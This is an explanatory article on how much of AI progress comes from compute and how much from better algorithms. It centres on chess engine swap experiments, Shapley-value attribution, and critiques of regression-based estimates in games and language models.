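# How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms, in games and in language tasks

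## What it means to divide progress between compute and algorithms

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways. They give the systems more computation, or "compute", and they find methods that get better results from the same amount. A chess program from the 2020s easily beats one from the 1990s, and language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, perform better in the 2020s than they did in the 2010s. In both cases the newer systems have better methods and far more powerful hardware. Dividing the progress between compute and algorithms means estimating how well the old methods would have done on the new hardware, and the new methods on the old.

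The split between compute and algorithms affects who can build capable systems, and when. If progress comes mostly from compute, it depends on chip supply and budgets. If it comes mostly from better algorithms, many others may soon be able to afford a capability that only the richest laboratories can afford this year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, discusses this consequence in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

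### Training compute and search compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers spend once to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. During training the model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters. Developers often do not publish the total. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe two ways to estimate it:

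- Count the operations for one prediction, multiply by three (the adjustment takes about twice as many operations as the prediction), then multiply by the number of examples processed, counting repeats.
- Multiply the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed actually used, for which 0.3 is often a reasonable guess. A hundred chips with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, running for ten days, give 100 × 10¹⁴ × 864,000 × 0.3, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

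The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule. For example, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Search compute is the computation a game program uses to choose a move. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score against good play. Each position it examines is a node. Multiplying nodes per second by seconds per move gives the search compute. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* calculates that a desktop processor examining 9.2 million nodes a second gets through 36.8 million nodes at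 four seconds a move.

Chess researchers mostly measure the compute used for search. Programmers wrote the scoring rules of older chess programs largely by hand, so there was little training to measure, and a faster computer lets a program look further ahead. Language models take a large amount of compute to train, which is a reason to measure training compute instead. Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose training compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about how much compute those systems took to run.

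Compute and algorithms are hard to separate in both games and language tasks. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, notes that modern chess programs may include opening books, endgame tables and learned scoring rules that took large computers to produce. Comparing only the search would credit some of that computation to better programming. With language models, the compute that gets missed can be used after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe a method in which a second model rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and picks the best. Each answer then takes about 200 times as much compute, and a figure for training compute leaves out that increase.

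### Expressing better algorithms as compute

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute. Hernandez and Brown measured it in image recognition by training later networks until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. One can also hold compute fixed and measure how much performance has risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways.

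A single technique gets the same treatment through its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the technique's benefit. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher performance.
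4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a new technique raises that to 70%. If a model without the technique would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 70%, the technique's gain is a factor of 5 in training compute.

Step 3 is the hardest, because usually nobody has trained the larger model. Comparing existing models sometimes gives a lower bound. Toolformer, a small language model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on some factual and mathematical tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20-fold. A gain on some tests may not carry over to others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human instructions and preferences, has a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following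 instructions but no gain on many other language tasks.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the algorithms in use. Hernandez and Brown report that the largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. They estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million times, with better algorithms accounting for the remaining factor of 25.

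Such a gain can also be expressed as a doubling time, which is how long algorithmic progress takes to have the same effect as doubling compute. The doubling time equals the length of the period divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the gain. A 44-fold gain over seven years is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15 or 16 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16. Conversely, a doubling time of eight months means a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times, per year.

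Dividing progress between compute and algorithms is simplest when an algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every size of training run, but some algorithms do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, so that a method can save a factor of 5 in a small run and 50 in a large one. Such a gain is scale-dependent, and it means little unless the amount of compute is also given.

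### Three scales of performance

Games, text prediction and question answering each have their own scale.

Chess and Go players use Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For player A against player B,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A player rated 200 points above the opponent can expect 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76 points per game. Only differences matter. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction.

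The usual measure for language models is loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A higher probability therefore means a smaller error, such as 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 1.39 for 25%. Lower loss is better, but it never reaches zero on real text because nobody can predict every word.

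Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. On a two-choice test, blind guessing scores 50%, so a score of 55% shows very little ability and 75% is halfway from guessing to perfection. Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun in a sentence refers to, usually offer two choices. Equal gains in accuracy can be unequal achievements. Hernandez and Brown give the example of two rises of five percentage points. The rise from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all the remaining errors, while the rise from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half.

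### Why the split depends on the order

Even with perfect measurements, the two contributions may have no unique size. Take an invented example, with an old and a new chess program, each run on an old and a new computer:

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 Elo | 2300 Elo |
| New program | 2500 Elo | 2900 Elo |

Total progress is 900 points. Upgrading the computer first adds 300 points, and the new program then adds 600. Installing the new program first adds 500 points, and the new computer then adds 400. Hardware's contribution is therefore 300 points (a third of the progress) or 400 points (44%), depending on the order, and the table gives no basis for choosing one order over the other.

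The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, gives each factor a single share by averaging its contribution over every possible order in which the factors can be added. Hardware gets (300 + 400)/2 = 350 points, or 39%, and the program gets (500 + 600)/2 = 550 points, or 61%. The shares always add up to the total. Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to image recognition with three factors (compute, data and algorithms), which can be added in six orders.

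Averaging is a fair convention, but it hides the fact that the new program gains 100 points more from the new computer than the old program does. Christiano treats software that is better adapted to bigger computers as a separate contribution, alongside better software and bigger computers. A programmer in 1995 had no reason to prepare for hardware that did not exist. A forecaster who wants to know what research could achieve on fixed hardware should therefore use the 500 points gained on the old hardware rather than the average.

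### What an estimate has to state

A statement such as "compute accounts for 60% of progress" means little until its author has stated five choices, each of which can change the percentage considerably.

- The performance scale, and the level on it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halves every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.7 months. Early networks might never have reached the harder target at any affordable size, so algorithms get nearly all the credit for it.
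- The period. Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms mattered more in the early years of their data and compute more in the later ones. Ho and colleagues saw the same drift in language models.
- The start and end systems. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a later image network, to algorithms. From ResNeXt-101 to the still later BiT-L, the share is 25%.
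- Whether "compute" includes higher spending or only better hardware. Between 2012 and 2019, by Hernandez and Brown's figures, algorithms improved efficiency 44-fold and hardware about 11-fold. Counted in doublings, algorithms supplied 61% of the combined gain. Set their 25-fold gain up to 2018 against the 300,000-fold growth in compute actually used, much of which developers simply paid for, and the share falls to 20%.
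- Whether data counts as algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models with the methods and text collections of successive years. Better methods between 2019 and 2025 were worth a factor of 3.7 in compute, and better text a factor of 12. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two in their records, so their figure for algorithmic progress includes both.

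The choice of whether to count higher spending probably causes the most confusion, since people use "hardware" and "compute" interchangeably. A chess enthusiast comparing two home computers is measuring how much chips have improved at a similar price. A laboratory that trains a model on ten times as many chips gets its extra compute by spending more.

### Three families of method

Researchers have three main ways to fill in the missing cases.

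Researchers can run a swap experiment, in which they test old and new programs on old and new hardware, or slow a modern computer down to imitate an old one. The results fill in a table like the one above. The method works where old programs still run, as they do in chess. Ho and colleagues describe a swap experiment in SAT solving, where a program must decide whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, so twenty years of better programs had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

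Researchers can fit a formula to historical records. They collect published systems with their dates, compute and performance, estimate how performance rises with compute, and credit algorithms with the remaining improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists attribute to technology because extra labour and capital do not explain it. With this method, errors in the compute figures are counted as algorithmic progress. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) used records from chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate in historical records because developers scaled up and improved their algorithms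 at the same time, a problem Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their own data.

Researchers can also retrain old and new models under controlled conditions, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute each version needs to reach a set target. This gives the clearest evidence about what caused an improvement, but only at sizes researchers can afford to train. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so their figures for the biggest systems depend on extending a fitted curve far beyond the models they trained.

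## Running old and new chess programs on old and new hardware

In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a good experiment that swapped the hardware of old and new chess programs. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, hippke, had already tested a new program on simulated old hardware, and then tested an old program on new hardware.

### Christiano's procedure

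In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asks for two matches between an old and a new engine, as chess players call a program that picks moves. With the details that he and hippke settled in the comments, the procedure is:

1. Choose two engines from very different years, each close to the best of its time, and a typical machine for each. Christiano suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and a recent version of Stockfish, an open-source engine.
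2. Measure how many nodes per second each engine examines on each machine. Extra thinking time can then stand in for faster hardware.
3. Use comparable time controls (the limits on thinking time), and give the engines only as much memory as a machine of the period had.
4. Remove opening books, which store good first moves, and endgame tables, which store the solutions of positions with few pieces.
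5. Run the old engine on its own hardware, and slow the new engine down until the two draw level.
6. Run the new engine on its own hardware, and give the old engine more and more time until the two draw level.
7. Check the ratings against a third engine, because a result between two programs can depend on quirks of the pairing.

Steps 5 and 6 each give a ratio. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware to beat the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. The first ratio measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second also includes the new engine's adaptation to bigger computers, so it will usually be larger.

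Christiano wanted engines without neural evaluation, and later explained that he preferred Stockfish 8 because it isolates the compute used during the game. Stockfish 12 and later versions score positions with a small neural network (NNUE) instead of hand-written rules, and a count of nodes leaves out the compute spent on training it. One commenter also pointed out that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 computer had.

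### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 desktop

hippke's first experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), corresponds to step 5. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, which served to calibrate the ratings. hippke slowed it by limiting the number of nodes it could search, then used old benchmark results to convert node counts into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and MIPS into calendar years.

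Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850 Elo, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat Kasparov in 1997. With Stockfish 8's methods, a desktop could have played at Kasparov's level three years earlier.

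The actual history of home computers gives a rough check. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had 2902 points and Kasparov 2851. Better software would therefore have brought that date forward by about twelve years. hippke estimates slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The agreement is only approximate because the Swedish list rates computers, while Kasparov earned his rating against people.

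hippke puts the error in the compute figures at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%, which matters little against a factor of hundreds. Memory is a bigger concern. Stockfish had the same amount at every speed, and hippke concedes that this may be unrealistic for very old machines. The description of the curve is also inconsistent in one place. It puts the fall below 3000 Elo at "a few times 10^3" MIPS, and calls this two to three orders of magnitude below the starting point of 10⁵, which would mean 100 to 1,000 MIPS. The shape of the curve between its two ends is therefore less certain than the result at Kasparov's level.

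### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Running a new program on an old machine fills only one of the two missing cells in the swap table. To fill the other, an old program on a new machine, hippke took two versions of Stockfish from about eight years apart and a good processor from each period costing less than about $1,000. The 2021 processor, an AMD 5950X, ran Stockfish at 78 million nodes a second, about eight times faster than the 10 million of the 2013 processor, an Intel i7-4770K.

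*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, and that it gained 189 Elo points with eight times as much. To estimate how much of the progress came from compute, hippke divided the 189 points by the rating gap between the two versions. The gap was 379 points on the list of CCRL, a group that rates many engines against one another, which puts compute's share at 50%. It was 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests of new versions against old ones, which puts the share at 30%. hippke therefore concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress.

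The difference between 379 and 631 shows how much self-play can inflate ratings. Two versions of one engine probably share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a small improvement decides more games between them than it would against unrelated engines. The CCRL figure of 379 is the better one to use.

The 50% share is still probably too high, because 379 points seems to be the wrong number to divide by. A share should compare hardware's gain with the whole gain, from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new machine. According to hippke, CCRL runs its list of fast games on a single type of processor, the i7-4770K, at about four seconds a move. If it rated both versions that way, the 379 points come from software alone and the hardware gain has to be added:

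| | 2013 processor | 2021 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | +189 |
| Stockfish 13 | +379 | about +568 |

The last cell assumes that Stockfish 13 gains as much from the faster processor as Stockfish 3 does. On that assumption, hardware accounts for 189 of 568 points, or 33%. With the inflated gap of 631 points, hardware's share would be 189 of 820 points, or 23%. hippke did not publish these percentages, which are calculated here from the published figures.

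The recalculation assumes that CCRL tested both versions on equal hardware. This is somewhat uncertain, because hippke also mentions older processors that CCRL used over the years and a 1997 engine whose rating still comes from an old machine. However, the i7-4770K was on the market in 2013, so CCRL could have used it for both versions. If CCRL tested Stockfish 3 on a slower machine, part of the 379 points would be due to hardware, and hardware's share would be higher than a third.

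The matches allow a check that does not need CCRL. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the compute, or 63 points for each of three doublings. It needed 32 times the compute, or five doublings, to draw level. If the last two doublings were worth no more than the first three, the software gap between the versions in these games was at most 315 points. With a gap of 315 points, hardware accounts for 189 of the combined 504 points, or 38%, and slightly more if the later doublings were worth less. Both calculations are consistent with a hardware share between a third and two-fifths.

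Two features of the test limit how far its result applies to chess engines in general. Stockfish 13 has neural evaluation, so the 32-fold advantage includes whatever its developers gained by training a network on other computers. The games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less. hippke strongly expected the result to hold for longer games but did not test this.

### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

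For a comparison over a longer period, hippke chose Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Fritz is more famous, but its versions before 2001 do not work with the standard software for automatic matches.

In the first attempt, Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Its opponent's score of zero corresponds to an infinite rating difference in the Elo formula, so the result shows only that the gap is large. The match wasted computing time because the experiment requires an estimate of the gap's size.

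hippke then rented a server, ran 18 games at a time and collected 1,911 of them, without books, tables or thinking during the opponent's turn. Rebel drew 18 and won none. That makes 9 points, or 0.47%, for which the Elo formula gives a gap of about 930. hippke reports 941, plus or minus 63. The hardware share follows in four steps:

1. Stockfish 13 has a rating of 3630 at about this speed.
2. Rebel on the modern server is 941 points weaker, which puts it at 2689.
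3. Rebel had 2415 points in 1996 on a computer with a 90 MHz Pentium processor, so modern hardware added 274.
4. The whole gain, from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish 13 on a modern machine, is 1,215 points. Hardware's share is 274 of 1,215, or 23%.

The 22% is a share of the whole gain, unlike the 50% for the two versions of Stockfish. hippke compared the two directly and concluded that compute explains about half of the progress over 10 years and 22% over 25. When both are calculated as shares of the whole gain, compute's share falls much less steeply, from somewhat over a third to a little under a quarter.

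The hardware gain of 274 points is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it was calculated by subtracting figures from different sources. The margin of 63 points alone puts hardware's share anywhere from 17 to 28%. The ratings for Stockfish and Rebel come from different lists, and if one list rated programs 100 points higher than the other, the hardware gain would be off by all 100 points.

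The amount of extra compute is unclear too. hippke gives 17.5 million nodes per move on the server and 90,000 on the Pentium, a ratio of about 200. But the time control allowed about 2.1 seconds per move, and at the stated speed of 1.5 million nodes per second, the server would search only 3.2 million nodes, 35 times the Pentium's figure. Rebel may also have exceeded the time limit. In *Computer Chess Progress*, fierz abandoned plans to test Rebel because it overstepped its time, and hippke's original settings allowed it to run over by a full second.

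Opening positions are another weak point. Without a book, every game starts from the same position and engines may repeat the same moves, so 1,911 games can contain less information than 1,911 different games would. All 18 draws came in games where Rebel played white. fierz started each of 1,000 test games with an opening from a prepared collection, which avoids much of this problem without giving either engine its own book.

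Each game is more informative when the stronger engine is slowed down. hippke found that Stockfish 13 searching 20,000 nodes a move was about equal to Rebel searching 16 million, 800 times as many. On a laptop, that meant 0.026 seconds a move for Stockfish and 21 seconds for Rebel. Rebel had searched about 90,000 nodes a move on a 1990s Pentium, so Stockfish 13 needed less than a quarter of that number to match Rebel on a 2021 computer. A node takes different amounts of work in different engines, and Stockfish's neural network would have run slowly on a real Pentium, but on this evidence new software on old hardware is at least as good as old software on new hardware.

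### Repetitions with engines from 2025 and 2026

Chess enthusiasts have since repeated the slowing-down half of the experiment with newer engines. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* describes a test by a player known as EvilNalu. A tiny Raspberry Pi computer ran Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, at 1,600 nodes a second with one-thirtieth of its opponent's thinking time, to imitate a machine that searches about 50 nodes a second. The opponent was Stockfish 1.0, running at 1.8 million nodes a second. EvilNalu rated Stockfish 1.0 at about 2850 in this setup after comparing it with the version of Fritz that drew a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

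Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points out of 100, which is about 100 Elo below Stockfish 1.0. With twice the time it scored 59.5, about 70 Elo above. The two engines would have been level with Stockfish 17.1 searching roughly 75 nodes a second, about 1/24,000 of Stockfish 1.0's speed. The reduction in computation is smaller, because the newer engine does more work per node. On EvilNalu's machines, Stockfish 17.1 examined 35% as many nodes a second as Stockfish 6.

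In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), Agron Kovaci matched Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6.03, an engine with traditional evaluation, on a single computer, so both had the same processor. Houdini had 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move, and Stockfish had one-hundredth of that. Houdini also had 256 MB of memory for storing positions it had already searched, while Stockfish had 16 MB. Stockfish won by 65.5 to 34.5, a difference of about 110 Elo, so its advantage was worth more than a factor of 100 in search compute.

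Kovaci then played Houdini against 20 neural engines at the same odds, and Houdini scored 49.5% over 800 games. A hundredfold saving is therefore typical of the strong engines of the 2020s, though Stockfish does somewhat better. After 720 games, the engines' scores against Houdini ranged from 65% for Stockfish 17 to 40% for Horsie. Each engine had played only 36 games by then, too few to rank the engines in between reliably.

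All the newer engines in these two tests have neural evaluation, so the savings are in search compute only.

### Memory, and the hardware engines were built for

Old computers were slower and also had less memory. hippke estimates that a larger table for storing searched positions adds only a few Elo to Stockfish, that opening books matter little, and that the largest endgame tables, at 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo. Critics reply that memory affects which programs people can write.

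In the thread *The future of computer chess* on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, Czub (2025) proposed a severe test. If today's methods are really better, programs that use them should beat the best chess computers of the early 1990s on the same 8-bit chip, with 64 KB for the program and 8 KB of working memory. Christopher Whittington, a programmer from that era, argued that modern engines build up knowledge of a position during the search, which takes both speed and memory. He thought most of the progress came because hardware allowed it. Another contributor, syzygy, answered that a computer from 2005 could have 2 GB of memory, and that 512 MB is more than enough for Stockfish without its neural network.

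Both sides have a point. Memory would be an obstacle on an 8-bit machine, or for neural evaluation on a 1990s desktop, but it was only a minor one for traditional engines on computers from the 2000s. Zhukov (2025) pointed the thread to ice4, an engine that fits in 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3151. Strong play can therefore require little program code, although a program's size does not determine how much working memory it uses.

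Fast computers also help programmers improve software, which makes the two contributions harder to separate. Stockfish and similar engines improve through many small steps. Ionita notes in *Computer Chess Progress* that detecting a gain of 2 or 3 Elo takes tens of thousands of test games, which a team in 1995 could not have played. Part of the credit for such gains therefore belongs to the hardware that ran the tests, even when the resulting program would have worked on an old machine. In the thread, smatovic (2025) concludes that hardware and software evolved together and that nobody can separate them.

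In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, bob stressed that faster hardware had made new software possible. In the same debate, syzygy observed that programmers tune engines in extremely short games. A very short game on a fast processor involves about as much search as a normal game on a processor twenty years older. Modern engines may therefore suit old hardware better than Christiano feared, which would help explain why they play so well when slowed down.

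The argument does not hold at very low speeds, because nobody tunes Stockfish to search only a few moves ahead. *Stockfish_dev is probably stronger than Sargon 1978 v1.00* (Oster, 2020) was part of a dispute over Stockfish's weak play at a depth of six half-moves. One programmer thought this weakness unimportant because Stockfish reaches a depth of 15 almost instantly on a modern computer, but it would matter a great deal on a machine from 1980.

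### Why extra search brings less and less

The Elo gain from doubling compute shrinks as an engine gets more compute. In his exchange with Christiano, hippke put the gain at about 300 points per doubling when an engine has very little compute, about 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and about 30 after some ten doublings. The later tests roughly fit this pattern. Stockfish 17.1 gained about 170 points when EvilNalu doubled its time from the equivalent of 50 nodes a second, while Stockfish 3 gained 63 points per doubling at millions of nodes. Rebel gained 36 points per doubling if its compute grew 200-fold, or 53 if it grew 35-fold.

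The structure of search explains part of the decline. If each further half-move of depth multiplies the number of positions by b, searching to depth d means examining about N = b^d positions, so d = log N / log b. Each doubling of compute therefore adds the same small amount of depth. If every half-move of depth were worth the same number of points, the gain per doubling would be constant.

But extra depth also becomes less valuable as the search gets deeper. Searching one half-move further changes an engine's choice of move less often at depth 20 than at depth 5, and strong engines draw many of their games whatever the difference in compute. In Kovaci's test, 64% of the first 720 games were draws. If the value of an extra half-move is proportional to 1/d, where d is the search depth, the rating grows with log d. Since depth grows with the logarithm of compute, the rating then grows with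 the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. hippke fitted a curve of this form to results for Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3, with different fitted values for each engine.

### A formula for the changing split

The double logarithm became the basis of a small model in December 2021, in the comments under Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which criticises attempts to forecast human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had discussed the chess experiment with Christiano, defended focusing mainly on hardware in such forecasts. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few, and he interpreted the available studies, including the chess experiments, as evidence that more of the progress came from hardware.

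Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant research effort keeps producing new algorithms. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable amount of extra compute. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which the returns drop steeply, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. He would attribute progress within the extended range mainly to hardware, even though the new algorithm made it possible.

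Charlie Steiner interpreted hippke's results differently, arguing that if exponentially growing compute produces only slowly growing performance, a rapid fall in the price of compute does not prove that hardware drives most of the progress. Shulman replied that new algorithms work badly on old hardware, and Steiner pointed out that modern Stockfish beats historical engines given equal resources, until memory runs out.

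Christiano then used hippke's graphs to compare Fritz, the 1995 champion, with Stockfish 8. A team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. A team with modern hardware instead could have cut that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software progress therefore looks several times less important than hardware progress for reaching 1995 performance, but far more important for reaching 2015 performance, because the old algorithms basically cannot reach that level with any amount of compute.

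Steiner replied with a formula, leaving out all constants:

Elo = log(log C) + t,

where C is compute and t is time. The first term is the contribution of search, and the second assumes that better software adds points at a steady rate. If compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then log C = t and

Elo = log t + t.

The rate of progress is the derivative, 1/t + 1. The part due to compute is 1/t, which shrinks with time, and the part due to software is always 1. Compute therefore contributes more before t = 1, and software contributes more afterwards. Between t = 0.1 and t = 1, compute adds log 10, or 2.3 points, and software adds 0.9, so compute's share is 72%. Between t = 1 and t = 10, compute adds 2.3 again but software adds 9, so compute's share drops to 20%.

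Software would still overtake hardware if hardware grew faster. If C = e^(gt), then log(log C) = log g + log t, so the growth rate g only adds a constant. But the point at which software overtakes hardware depends on the unit of compute, because t = 0 is when C equals one unit. Counting compute in thousands of nodes instead of single nodes moves that point, so the formula cannot date it without a fit to real ratings.

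The formula's gain per doubling also declines too slowly to match hippke's rough figures. It would fall from 300 to 30 points in ten doublings only if the engine started at one or two nodes a move. The formula adds the contributions of hardware and software, so new software would gain the same number of points on any computer, but Christiano's comparison of 1995 and 2015 performance suggests that the gain depends on the computer. The formula does agree with the experiments on direction, since hardware's share was lower over the long Rebel comparison than between the two versions of Stockfish, but two uncertain percentages are weak evidence for a law.

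Steiner treated the model as a guess about chess and added that other problems would scale differently. He wrote that he thought "this is the case for text models and things like the Winograd schema challenges," which in context means that language tasks scale differently from chess. He gave no data for this and did not say whether compute or algorithms would matter more for language tasks.

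## Estimating the split from game records and from programs that teach themselves

Tournament records reach further back than swap experiments, to the 1950s in chess, and they cover Go as well. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used such records to estimate how playing strength rises with compute. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect programs for which both an Elo rating and a figure for computing power exist.
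2. Take the base-10 logarithm of the computing power, so that every tenfold increase counts as one step.
3. Fit a straight line, Elo = a + b × log₁₀(compute). The slope b is the number of points that go with a tenfold increase in compute.
4. Calculate R-squared, the fraction of the variation in Elo that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every program lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line is no help in predicting ratings.

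The chess records run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, with computing power measured in positions examined per second. The Go analysis starts in 1990 and uses hardware speed, in FLOP per second, as its measure of computing power. Go programs rarely had Elo ratings, so the researchers inferred them from the opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, which the weaker side places on the board before the game.

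| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
| R-squared | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical distance from the line | 180 Elo | 396 Elo |

Thompson and colleagues treat R-squared as the contribution of compute. By that measure, compute explains 88% of the variation in chess, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithms. In Go, compute explains 49%.

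### Why R-squared is not a share of progress

R-squared measures how closely the programs cluster around the line. It can be high even when better algorithms caused much of the progress, because algorithms and hardware improved during the same years.

Suppose that chess programs gain 121 Elo points from each tenfold increase in compute, and another 17 points a year from better algorithms. In the records, chess compute grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Compute would then add 121 × 0.14, or 17 points a year, as much as algorithms. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute takes about seven years, during which algorithms add another 121 points. A line fitted to Elo and compute alone would therefore have a slope of 242 points per tenfold increase, the same as in the real data, and an R-squared of 1. The fit would attribute all of the gain to compute, although half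 of it came from algorithms.

If a tenfold increase in compute by itself adds b points, better algorithms add g points a year, and compute grows by r factors of ten a year, the fitted slope is b + g/r points per tenfold increase in compute.

When algorithms improve in jumps, programs scatter more widely around the line and R-squared falls, even if algorithms contribute no more in total. Go had large jumps, and ratings inferred from handicap games are probably less precise too. The lower R-squared in Go is therefore poor evidence that algorithms mattered more there than in chess.

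Yearly rates give something closer to a share. Multiplying the slope by the yearly growth in compute gives the points that compute supplied each year:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
| Growth in compute per year (log₁₀) | 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Elo per year from compute | 34 | 71 to 74 |
| Total Elo per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Compute's share | 90% | 85 to 88% |

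Thompson and colleagues did not publish these shares, which follow from their slopes and growth rates. The shares for chess and Go are similar, though their R-squared values are far apart. This similarity means little because the slope already includes the algorithmic trend. Multiplying the slope, b + g/r, by r gives b × r + g, which is all of the yearly progress. The calculation would therefore give a share near 100% for any game in which hardware and software both improved steadily.

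The estimate of 84 points a year for Go covers the period since the 1970s, but the estimate of compute growth covers only the years since 1990. If Go programs gained 100 points a year after 1990, compute's share would be 71 to 74%.

The paper also gives two different totals for the growth of Go compute, about a hundred billion-fold and 390 million-fold. The smaller total is the one to use, because at 0.29 steps a year it would take 30 years to reach, which fits a period that starts in 1990. The larger would take 38 years.

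For chess, the paper gives compute growth of 10⁸ since 1957, but elsewhere it gives a factor of only 140, alongside yearly growth rates of 14% and up. Growing by a factor of 140 at 14% a year takes about 38 years, so the smaller figure may describe a later and slower period. At that rate, compute would add 14 points a year instead of 34, even with the full slope of 242.

### The defence, and a stricter test

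Because two rising trends can correlate without one causing the other, Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments in each field, where engineers have tested what happens when a system gets more compute. They also argue that the systems' owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power if it did not help. They concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell. In their conclusion, they define compute's contribution to include "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

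The experiments prove that compute helps, but not that a tenfold increase is worth 242 points. The broad definition also covers more than the effect of faster hardware on an unchanged program. A forecaster who wants that effect alone needs a narrower figure, which tests on single programs supply. In hippke's experiments, Stockfish 3 gained the equivalent of 209 points per tenfold increase in compute, and Rebel gained 120 to 176. At 0.14 tenfold increases a year, such gains come to 17 to 29 points a year, or 45 to 78% of chess progress.

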